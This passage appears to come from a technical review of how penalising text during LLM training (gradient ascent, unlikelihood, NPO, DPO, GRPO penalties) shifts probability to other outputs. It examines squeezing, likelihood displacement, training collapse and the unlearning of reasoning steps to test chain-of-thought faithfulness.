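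In a real model the hidden states change as well. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, cover this case with a formula for how one gradient step in context u changes the log-probabilities of all tokens in context o:

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

Here η is the step size. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of η.

G, the residual term, is the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit in the trained context. It depends on the loss and the model's current prediction, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. For the unlikelihood step on "cancel", G is positive for "cancel" and negative for every other token.

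The similarity term K measures how far a push on the logits in u moves the logits in o through the weights they share. If only the output layer trains, K is the inner product of the two hidden states, and a push on one token's logit affects only that token's logit. If the whole network trains, K is a matrix with a row and a column for every token, so a push on "cancel" can also move "offset" directly. K also explains why a network trained on pictures of handwritten 4s gives the label "4" more probability for pictures of 9s, which have a similar shape.

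A is the normalisation term, which turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities in o. A token can therefore lose probability even when its logit rises, if the other logits rise more on average.

### The squeezing effect

When gradient ascent penalises a token with probability p, the logit of the likeliest alternative rises most. Subtracting the weighted average gives a simple rule for small steps: a permitted token i gains probability only if

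pᵢ + p > S,

where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, including p.

When "cancel" has a probability of 0.60, S is 0.435. Since p alone exceeds S, every alternative gains probability. When "cancel" has a probability of 0.01 and the others have 0.62, 0.25 and 0.12, S is 0.46. Only "offset" passes the test, so it takes probability from "compound" and the rest, which is the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger for unlikely text because a rare token has little probability to lose, yet ascent pushes it down at almost full strength. It is also stronger when predictions are confident, because S approaches 1 when one token holds nearly all the probability.

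Unlikelihood squeezes far less per step here, because it pushes so weakly on rare tokens.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single step of any size with fixed hidden states, the penalised token's probability always falls and that of the most likely alternative always rises. They describe the other effects as trends. In a toy classifier with 50 classes, they used gradient ascent to penalise a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely class gained a great deal of probability and all the others lost some, including three that had been fairly likely. When they penalised the most likely class instead, its probability moved mainly to those three, and the unlikely classes hardly changed.

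Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the toy experiment with 50 and 1,000 classes. For an unlikely class, they report extreme squeezing but also a practically frozen update, with a maximum change of about 0.000003. Both can be true if the top class already has nearly all the probability. If its probability is 0.99999, a unit ascent step on a rare class moves almost no probability, yet it multiplies the probability of every class except the top and penalized ones by about 0.37. That is a drop of 1 in log-probability, but it would not be visible on a plot of probabilities. The replication supports the direction of the effect more than its practical size.

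### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 5,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets. DPO, from which NPO derives, trains a model to make a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses not used in training, such as rewordings by ChatGPT and random sentences.

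The probability of the rejected responses fell fastest, followed by that of their rewordings and then that of rewordings of the chosen responses. The similarity term predicts this ordering, which means that a penalty can also lower the probability of paraphrases. But almost all the tracked responses became less likely, even the chosen ones after prolonged training, so a drop in a paraphrase's probability is weak evidence that the model has dropped the idea. The gap between the two sets of rewordings is more informative, since the general decline affects both.

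The missing probability went to the most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response, and this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response raised that response's own log-probability only from −130 to −90. The top tokens need not form a good or even coherent answer, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the previous top tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that these sharper predictions could explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases.

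The models also treated some texts as similar that a human reader would consider different. In the fine-tuning runs, training on one ChatGPT response strongly raised the probability of the others, regardless of how much their meanings differed. If a shared style has this effect, a penalty on flawed traces from one source may suppress that source's style as much as its mistakes.

Mouiche and Bahi measured squeezing in newer runs and found that it varies a lot between models. The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on one dataset. Their gate multiplies the rejected response's term by a weight that falls once the response is unlikely.

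| | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| DPO with a gate on the whole response | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| DPO with a gate on its least likely tokens | +1.30 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

With ordinary DPO on the same dataset, chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The two models are about the same size, so size alone does not determine how strong the squeezing effect is.

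The gate's success fits the theory but does not show that squeezing is the cause. DPO's updates weaken as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows. The gate slows that growth, so the chosen responses also receive strong upward updates for longer. The token-based gate reversed the fall in the chosen responses' probability even though it never cuts the penalty below about 44% of its normal strength, which suggests that the prolonged upward updates matter.

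Ren and Sutherland proposed a different remedy, which is to train the model on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when the penalty starts. In their test, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time after four passes of DPO, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi found that the remedy did not stop the likelihood of chosen responses from falling (−12.20), though it reduced the fall for unrelated responses (−20.27). The remedy is unattractive for private facts because it first trains the model on the text that the developer wants to suppress.

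### Forbidden phrases that the model seldom writes

A developer might compile a long list of bad phrases from other models' traces and apply gradient ascent to all of them, including many that this model hardly ever writes. Suppose the first token of one such phrase has a probability of 0.00001 where the penalty applies, and the alternatives have 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. A unit ascent step lowers the forbidden phrase's probability by at most 0.00001, but it raises the top alternative from 0.62 to 0.71 and lowers the other two.

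If the model's most likely alternative to a forbidden phrase is an unlisted flawed step, the penalty reinforces that step. If the alternative is the correct step, the model may improve for a reason unrelated to the forbidden phrase. In either case, a longer list of forbidden phrases makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write.

It therefore helps to measure how likely the model is to write each phrase in the contexts where the penalty would apply, and to drop the phrases it rarely writes. Unlikelihood loss largely avoids the problem of penalizing rare phrases, but NPO does not at first, because its first step is as strong as gradient ascent's even on rare text.

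### When the opposite answer rises

Squeezing moves probability towards whatever was already likely. Razin and colleagues studied a different mechanism, in which the direction of the output vectors determines which tokens gain probability. They call the result likelihood displacement, where the preferred response becomes less likely during preference training even as its lead over the rejected one grows.

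The researchers showed this with prompts that each contained a statement and asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, while "yes" and "Yeah" gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained included "No" and "Never".

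In their explanation, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. A made-up example shows how this can help the opposite answer. Suppose "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, and let the output vectors be (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 0.5) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −0.5), which points partly towards "Yes". Moving the hidden state by that amount changes the logit of "Never" by −1.0, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. DPO also changes the output vectors, which directly raises "No" and lowers "Never", so "No" loses probability only if the movement of the hidden state outweighs this.

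The same reasoning applies to a penalty with no preferred answer. Gradient ascent on the loss for "Never" moves the hidden state away from that word's output vector. The output vector for "No" points in a similar direction, so the probability of "No" tends to fall too, while that of "Yes" tends to rise.

This weakens the earlier prediction that synonyms rise. Suppose the output vectors of "cancel" and "offset" have a similarity of 0.8, those of the other tokens are unrelated, and all vectors have length 1. The unlikelihood step on "cancel" then changes the logit of "offset" by +0.375 through the output layer and by about −0.105 through the hidden state, or +0.27 in total. The logit of the correct word, "compound", rises by 0.15 through each route, or 0.30 in total. The synonym's logit still rises, but now by less than the correct word's. With shorter hidden states or longer output vectors,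 it could fall. Whether a penalty spreads to synonyms or shifts probability to them therefore depends on the model, not just the loss formula.

### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the model's hidden states over all positions in the preferred response to get H₊, and do the same for the rejected response to get H₋. The score is

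H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊.

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of one should also lower the other's. Among models trained on sets of 512 response pairs, those trained on higher-scoring sets consistently showed larger drops in the probability of the preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops, so shared wording is a poor guide to how far a penalty will spread.

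The practical harm was clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall, as did adding an ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred responses, though the added loss raised refusals less.

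Most pairs of hidden states have positive inner products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the CHES score. A long flawed trace paired with a short corrected one may therefore be risky to train on. CHES does not apply directly to unlikelihood or NPO, which have no preferred response, but a developer could compute its first term for a forbidden span and a piece of text that the model should still be able to produce.

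*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats displacement and squeezing as the same phenomenon. However, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that with fixed hidden states, the squeezing terms cancel when training raises one token and lowers another by the same amount in the same context. Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments have this form, so simple squeezing cannot explain why "Yes" rose in them.

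The cancellation ends once two responses diverge, since their later words follow different text. Ren tested this with a 16-token vocabulary, random sequences and fixed hidden states. Raising the probability of some sequences made the predictions flatter. Raising some and lowering an equal number made the predictions more concentrated, because the upward pushes were spread across many tokens while the downward ones kept shifting probability to the tokens that were already most likely. Adding a corrected trace alongside a flawed one therefore does not cancel the squeezing in the flawed trace after the two diverge.

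Luo and colleagues attribute squeezing to the curvature of the loss. A negative update magnifies the model's prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. To counter this, they make a small, temporary change to the output layer's weights before computing each gradient. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this slowed the fall in the probabilities of rejected responses and stopped the probabilities of the model's top choices from rising.

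### How much of this holds in full models

The proofs cover much simpler settings than the training runs.

| Prediction | What the proof assumes | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| The penalised token falls and the likeliest alternative rises | One step on one token, fixed hidden states | Top choices rose in Ren and Sutherland's runs; chosen responses barely fell in LLaMA-7B |
| Unlikely text causes more squeezing | A trend in Ren and Sutherland's analysis, not a general theorem | More fine-tuning before DPO made responses fall faster during it |
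| Preferred text can fall and opposite text can rise | Very small steps, one training pair, hidden states that move independently | One-word answers in three models; refusals in two |
| Effects spread in proportion to similarity | One small step | Rewordings of rejected responses fell faster than rewordings of chosen ones |

Ren and Sutherland extend the one-step formula to a whole training run by assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly on handwritten digits, where the ranking of influences settled after the early part of training. The full calculation took too much compute for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on the influence, which was also fairly stable.

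Razin and colleagues let hidden states change, but treat each text's hidden state as a separate set of numbers. A real network computes all of them with shared weights, so changing one also changes others. Their score works on real datasets, which suggests that the simplification keeps something important, but this does not show which paraphrases will gain probability. They leave open where the probability goes in general.

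Most of the language-model evidence comes from log-probabilities of fixed responses to preference prompts, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. A reasoning model writes a long trace in which each new word changes the context for the next. Every paraphrase on a test list could become less likely while the model starts using one that isn't on the list.

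## Experiments that penalise flawed reasoning to improve it

Researchers who penalise flawed reasoning usually judge the result by how many problems the model solves afterwards. Some penalise every token of every wrong answer, while others penalise only selected tokens. Accuracy rises in most of these experiments, but it can rise for reasons other than the removal of a particular flaw.

### Training on wrong answers alone

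Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. To study these effects separately, Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. One copy learned only from its wrong responses and the other only from its correct ones. Each copy generated eight responses per problem in each round, and neither was trained with a KL term to keep it close to the original model.

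They then measured the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct. The table gives this percentage for k = 1 and k = 256 on the MATH test set and two competitions.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC 2023, 1 try | AMC 2023, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
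| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO, which uses both | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Penalties alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, although no update directly reinforced a correct answer. The original model already solved 96.9% of these problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the penalised model solved the same share. Correct solutions became more frequent, but this test shows no sign that the model found new ones. On AIME 2025, the gain at 256 attempts was two problems out of 30.

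Training on correct responses alone made the model repeat a narrower set of solutions, so it no longer solved some problems that the original could occasionally solve. The penalised model's predictions stayed about as varied as the original's.

The researchers also trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its "thinking mode" turned off, so that it showed its working in the answer itself instead of writing a long trace first. After being penalised for wrong responses, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems in a single try, compared with 94.5% for the original model in thinking mode. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability that the model already had in thinking mode. Training on correct responses alone brought no improvement.

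With penalties alone, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. A penalty stops once the model stops making the mistake, but this did not protect the model indefinitely. One likely reason is that a model keeps failing the hardest problems, so it keeps being penalised for them. Restoring the reward for correct responses at a tenth of its usual strength prevented the decline.

Training a model to imitate wrong-answer traces, rather than penalising them, can also improve its accuracy. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used ordinary likelihood training on 19,000 such traces from a public collection of reasoning by the model R1. The accuracy of the trained model, a Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, rose by 31.67% on AIME 2024, and across benchmarks it ended up 5–10% behind a model trained on traces with correct answers. People who read the wrong-answer traces found that they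 often included reconsideration of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches, which are useful to practise even when the final answer is wrong.

The two results are compatible, because Zhu and colleagues penalised a model's own mistakes, while another model learned a better way of working from the R1 traces. Accuracy rose whether training made wrong answers less likely or more likely. A wrong trace contains much besides its mistake, and the final score cannot be used to separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the rest.

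### Right steps inside wrong answers

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how the likelihood of correct responses changes when GRPO penalises wrong ones. They used questions that a model answered correctly in some responses and incorrectly in others. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and reset the model before the next question.

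That log-probability should rise, because the update reinforces those responses. For many questions it hardly changed, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a considerable share of them. The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the correct responses to many of the affected questions gained several times as much probability. For some other questions, the penalties helped.

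In one of their examples, the question is how many numbers are both odd and a prime below 30, and the answer is 9. A wrong response lists all ten primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it leaves out 29 and answers 8. GRPO penalises the whole response equally, including the correct list of primes, which the correct response also contains. In another example, the response marked wrong had the right answer in the wrong format.

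Their remedy scores each token in a wrong response by how much penalising it would lower the probability of the correct responses. The method compares that token with every token in every correct response to the same question. For each pair, it multiplies the inner product of the two hidden states by the similarity of the model's prediction errors at the two positions, then sums the results. This applies the theory of spread from the previous section during training. In the example, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

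The method sets the cut-off by averaging the token scores within each correct response, taking the lowest of these averages, and multiplying it by an adjustable factor. It then reduces or removes the penalty on any token in a wrong response that scores above the cut-off. The calculation needs at least one correct response to the question, so it does not help with problems that the model always gets wrong.

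In the one-update test, sparing the selected tokens raised the probability of correct responses more than plain GRPO did on every question shown, while sparing the same number of random tokens helped only a little. The effect on accuracy was smaller. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with tokens spared |
|---|---|---|---|
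| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The largest gain, in the 3B model, depends on one small benchmark, AMC, where the model solved five more of the 40 problems. Its average over the other four benchmarks was slightly lower than with plain GRPO. Each model gave one answer per problem, so chance could account for differences of this size. However, the overall score rose in every comparison, including a further run of the mathematics model on harder problems (37.8 to 39.6).

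Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards for correct responses and no penalties. It scored 39.8, so the penalties added only 1.3 points to a total gain of 22. In Zhu and colleagues' larger model, penalties without rewards produced nearly the full single-try gain on MATH. Rewards or penalties alone can thus produce most of the improvement in a model of this family, so it is hard to attribute a gain specifically to suppressing mistakes.

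Shared steps also make it harder to choose which mistakes to train on. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that near-misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do. Its own method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. But near-misses share the most steps with correct solutions, so if Deng and colleagues are right, penalising every step in them does the most unintended damage. Developers would therefore most need to locate the error in the mistakes that teach the model most.

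### Collapse in search agents

The same mechanism may be able to make training collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer factual questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

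In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the probability of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability declined slowly but the reward kept rising, so someone watching only the reward would have missed the decline. After that, the probability fell sharply, the gradients grew out of control, and then the reward fell too.

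Part of the explanation is again that correct and wrong responses share steps. By training step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as the first query of a correct response, yet GRPO penalised these queries along with the rest of the wrong response. The probability of first queries fell especially fast, and the model eventually wrote random tokens in their place. Deng, Li and colleagues describe a spiral in which falling probabilities lead to low-confidence responses, and penalties on those responses have larger gradients, which lower the probabilities further.

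Their remedy adds a loss whenever an update makes a query or answer less likely overall, provided that the response containing it scored at least the group average. The loss applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. Without it, one 3B model collapsed around step 200. With the loss weighted at 0.01, the model collapsed around step 220, and at 0.2 training remained stable. Compared with the best checkpoint that earlier researchers had saved before a collapse, the average score over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.336 to 0.441 for that 3B model and from 0.350 to 0.480 for the 7B base model.

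The added loss is a kind of retain term that holds the model near its recent behaviour. Other ways of doing this might also have prevented the collapse, so the loss's success does not prove that shared steps were the main cause. Other researchers have blamed collapse on differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it.

### Failed search paths

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Countdown, the target varies. A program can use a language model to explore many combinations, but *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (2025) points out that generating and checking so many candidates takes a lot of computation. In the final version of that paper, *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained the model to find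 solutions without the external search. They applied likelihood training to successful search paths and unlikelihood training, with a small weight α, to failed ones.

The resulting models had success rates around 23% higher than search at inference time and ran 180 times faster. Most of this advantage came from the training data, which was generated by search instead of the model's usual reasoning. Adding the unlikelihood term improved results further compared with training on successful paths alone, and also outperformed methods based on preference pairs.

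A small α makes sense because successful and failed paths share steps. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player can start with 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves 3, 3 and 4. Continuing with 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 succeeds, while 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 + 4 = 13 fails. If the first step appears once in each set, likelihood training raises the logit of a token with probability p in that step by 1 − p, and unlikelihood training lowers it by αp, so the two balance at p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, training would hold the token at a probability of 0.5, even though the step is good. With α = 0.01, the balance is at 0.99, or about 0.91 if ten failed paths share the step.

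A smaller learning rate reduced the damage that naive fine-tuning did to the model's ability to search. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause such damage too, so the finding does not show that the penalty was responsible. With smaller updates, the model also forgets the failed paths less thoroughly in the same number of steps.

These puzzles provide little evidence about removing a flawed kind of step. The equation 3 × 3 = 9 is correct, and with other numbers it might lead to the solution. The failed paths have only their failure in common, so a better score means the model chooses better among valid steps.

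### Penalising what a careless student would write

Pei and colleagues come closer to targeting a flaw. The model first solves each problem. It then reads the problem and its solution and writes two or three sentences beginning "You are a student who...". These must include a bad habit that would corrupt the most fragile step, a shortcut that introduces a subtle error, and a ban on the check that would have caught the error. For the shop problem, the model might describe a student who adds successive percentages without asking what each applies to.

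The two frozen copies of the original model then score the solution, one with this description and one (the reference model) without it. The gate penalises the tokens that the description made more likely, and the other tokens receive only the weak KL term. The method never uses the correct answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on MATH problems for two passes through the data. They compared the method with three others: self-distillation, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution; Intuitor, which rewards confident responses; and TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The table gives the average change in points over seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

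| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Self-Distillation | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Self-distillation from correct solutions | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Intuitor | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| TTRL | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The gains in the two larger models are very unlikely to be due to chance, with 95% intervals of 5.4 to 9.5 points and 4.0 to 7.9 points. The gains were largest on hard problems. The 4B model's score rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH-500. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by an average of 8.3 points.

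The researchers ran all of this training and the main tests with thinking mode off. With thinking on, the untrained 4B model already scored 75.8% on AIME 2024, so much of the gain may again reflect an ability the model had in its other mode. When the researchers tested the trained model with thinking on, the average gain shrank to 3.0 points. More than half of that came from a 12-point gain on OlympiadBench, and the other six benchmarks rose by 1.5 points on average. The OlympiadBench result is odd because the untrained model scored slightly lower there with thinking on than with it off. Truncated responses or problems with the answer format could have lowered that score.

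### More checking, or fewer mistakes

In the 4B model's responses to three competitions, Pei and colleagues counted expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check", which other developers train models to avoid. Training with a penalty on careless reasoning raised the average from 3.6 per response to 7.5. Self-distillation from correct solutions instead reduced it to 2.2, and Intuitor reduced it to 0.8.

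The increases in checking do not closely match the gains in accuracy, so they are weak evidence that more checking explains the better answers. On AIME 2024, the count rose only from 6.8 to 6.9, while accuracy rose by 12 points. On the HMMT competition, the count rose from 1.7 to 8.1, but accuracy rose by only 5.5 points. The counts are also per response, so longer responses would raise them even if the model checked no more often per line of working.

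A geometry problem from AIME 2025 shows how checking can help even when a careless guess remains in the reasoning trace. The original model failed all eight attempts. In the solution that the paper summarises, it guessed a convenient symmetric value and submitted the result without testing it. The trained model succeeded in four of eight attempts. In a successful solution, it tried the same kind of guess, including the value that the original had submitted, but found that the numbers did not agree and switched to an equation that gave the answer.

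The method also needed its KL term. Without it, the 4B model's predictions oscillated and then moved far from the original model's, with a collapse around step 120. The sigmoid limits the penalty on each token but not the total drift over many updates. As the model drifts, it writes text that is unfamiliar to the frozen copies, and the differences between the copies become a poor indicator of carelessness.

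### Wikipedia instead of carelessness

Results from the paper's variants cast the most doubt on the idea of suppressing specific flaws. In one variant, the researchers replaced the careless student with a random Wikipedia passage, introduced as context that might be useful. The gate then penalised the tokens that the irrelevant passage made more likely. On four benchmarks, the 4B model gained 7.8 points with the standard method and 7.3 with descriptions based on the question alone, and the Wikipedia version performed competitively with both.

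When the researchers used the loss as a negative reward, Wikipedia gave the largest average gains, in points, on four benchmarks at every size.

| Second prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless student, based on the current solution | +2.5 | +5.1 | +2.8 |
| Random Wikipedia passage | +5.0 | +5.9 | +5.8 |

Pei and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text disturbs reasoning more generally and so exposes a wider range of weaknesses. If so, the method suppresses what a distracted model tends to write, and no one has specified which flaws that includes.

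The penalty might help even if it doesn't specifically target flawed reasoning. Almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities at points where the model is unsure, and the gate keeps every upward shift. The penalty would then fall mainly on uncertain choices, whatever their content, and push the model towards alternatives. If so, a prompt describing a *careful* student might also work, as might shuffling the gate values at random among the uncertain tokens. The three alternatives in the paper include neither control. Descriptions based on outdated solutions did work less well than those based on current ones, which is some evidence that content matters, but the difference was at most about one point in the negative-reward runs.

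The gate is also less precise than intended in choosing tokens. On 100 training problems, the researchers compared its average value on "style" tokens, such as punctuation, "the", "so" and "wait", with its average on "task" tokens, such as numbers and mathematical symbols. The ratio of style to task was 3.4 with descriptions based on the model's solution and 2.6 with Wikipedia passages. Both are better than the 5.4 for self-distillation from correct solutions, but a gate that singled out mathematical content would have a ratio below 1. Some of the weight on style tokens may be justified, since a hasty conclusion can begin with "so".

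### Accuracy and a named flaw

A rise in accuracy shows that the model can still reason after the penalty, at least on the kind of problem tested, and that fewer mistakes reach the final answer. It does not show which kinds of mistake now reach it less often. Qwen3-4B averaged about 37% on the seven benchmarks before training. If one named flaw caused a twentieth of its errors, removing that flaw completely would add about 3 points at most. A gain of 7.5 points could therefore occur with the flaw untouched, and a developer who did remove it might see a change too small to distinguish from chance on a 30-problem competition.

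Suppose that training against "The two changes cancel out" doubles the share of shop problems that a model gets right. The model may have stopped making the mistake, it may still write the sentence and then correct itself, as in the geometry problem, or it may have become more careful with every kind of problem because the penalty disrupted its first guesses. All three would give the same score. To distinguish them, researchers would have to count the mistake in all its phrasings, in both correct and wrong responses, and compare the count with that of a model trained against something unrelated.

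## Experiments that remove a reasoning step or a set of facts

Unlearning experiments target something specific, such as one sentence of a reasoning trace or everything a model knows about an author, so researchers can check how training affected it. Some researchers have also trained models against unrelated text for comparison, and much of the apparent effect of removing a reasoning step also appeared in those models.

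### Removing one sentence of a trace

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tested whether the reasoning a model writes matches the knowledge it uses to answer. They trained the model against a single sentence of its written reasoning, then asked the same question again without letting it reason first. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had relied on the information in that sentence. Deleting the sentence from the written reasoning would not have been enough, because the model might still have the same information in its weights.

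The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote a reasoning trace for each question, usually six to nine sentences long. For each sentence, training restarted from the original model and ran for five updates. The loss gave equal weight to an NPO penalty on the sentence and a KL term on four steps from other traces. NPO's β was 0.1, low enough for the penalty to act much like gradient ascent. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses the same procedure.

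A mask limited both terms to content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers). Without it, the models often lost the ability to write out reasoning at all. The researchers updated only the second of the two feed-forward matrices in each layer because earlier research had found that this part of the network acts as a store of memories, although other predictions also depend on that matrix.

### Efficacy and specificity

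Efficacy is the relative fall in the sentence's probability,

E = (p before − p after) / p before,

given the original question and the preceding steps. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it averaged 43.2%. This figure is hard to interpret. The paper describes p as length-normalised, but its formula multiplies the token probabilities together and divides by the number of tokens, which then cancels out of E. Read literally, a 20-token sentence with this efficacy has become 43% less likely as a whole, and each token has lost less than 3% of its probability. If p is instead the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a common way to adjust for length, each token has lost 43% and the whole sentence is about 80,000 times less likely than before.

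Tutek and colleagues want the original step to become a less likely way to reason while remaining a possible sequence of words. They do not aim for an efficacy of 100%, which would mean giving the step a probability of zero, because they expect that to damage the model's fluency.

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset whose answers stay the same after unlearning. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge it was 98.3%, or about one changed answer for every three unlearned models. The researchers chose the learning rate with the highest efficacy among those that kept specificity at about 95% or more. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only for the steps of ten traces per dataset because each run took a lot of computation.

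The table gives the results on ARC-Challenge, in percent.

| Model | Efficacy | Specificity | MMLU before and after | Questions where removing some step changed the answer | Steps whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 43.2 | 98.3 | 63.9, 63.8 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 98.1 | 60.4, 60.2 | 64.4 | 23.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.5 | 96.4 | 59.0, 58.9 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
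| Phi-3-mini | 40.8 | 99.5 | 69.9, 69.6 | 39.1 | 16.2 |

Removing a single sentence can change the model's answer to the question that sentence came from while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged. It can also greatly change the model's reasoning. In one example from LLaMA-3-8B, a single update moved all the probability from the original answer to two others, and the new reasoning trace contained arguments against the original answer.

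To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4o mini compare the traces from before and after unlearning. It classified the two as supporting different answers in 82% of LLaMA-3-8B's cases on ARC-Challenge, and in 67% to 94% of cases depending on the model and dataset. But the researchers included only cases where the model had switched to the same new answer with and without reasoning. A trace that leads to a new answer would normally support it, so these percentages show that the reasoning usually changed along with the answer, but not how often unlearning a step changes the reasoning.

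Stronger training changed more answers. In a trial on 30 ARC-Challenge questions, raising LLaMA-3-8B's learning rate fivefold increased efficacy from 35% to 76% and the share of changed answers from 47% to 70%. Across all such trials, efficacy and the share of changed answers had a correlation of about 0.93. Tutek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the traces generally reflect what the models use to answer. However, the higher learning rate also lowered specificity from 98% to 81%. A stronger update disturbs the model more overall, so the correlation could arise even if the content of the sentence did not matter.

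### The same training on irrelevant sentences

A specificity of 98.3% also allows more accidental changes to answers than it seems to. If training against any one sentence has a 1.7% chance of changing the answer to an unrelated question, and the effects are independent, the chance that at least one of about eight sentences in a trace changes the answer is about 13%. The chance is higher if a change after any of the five updates counts.

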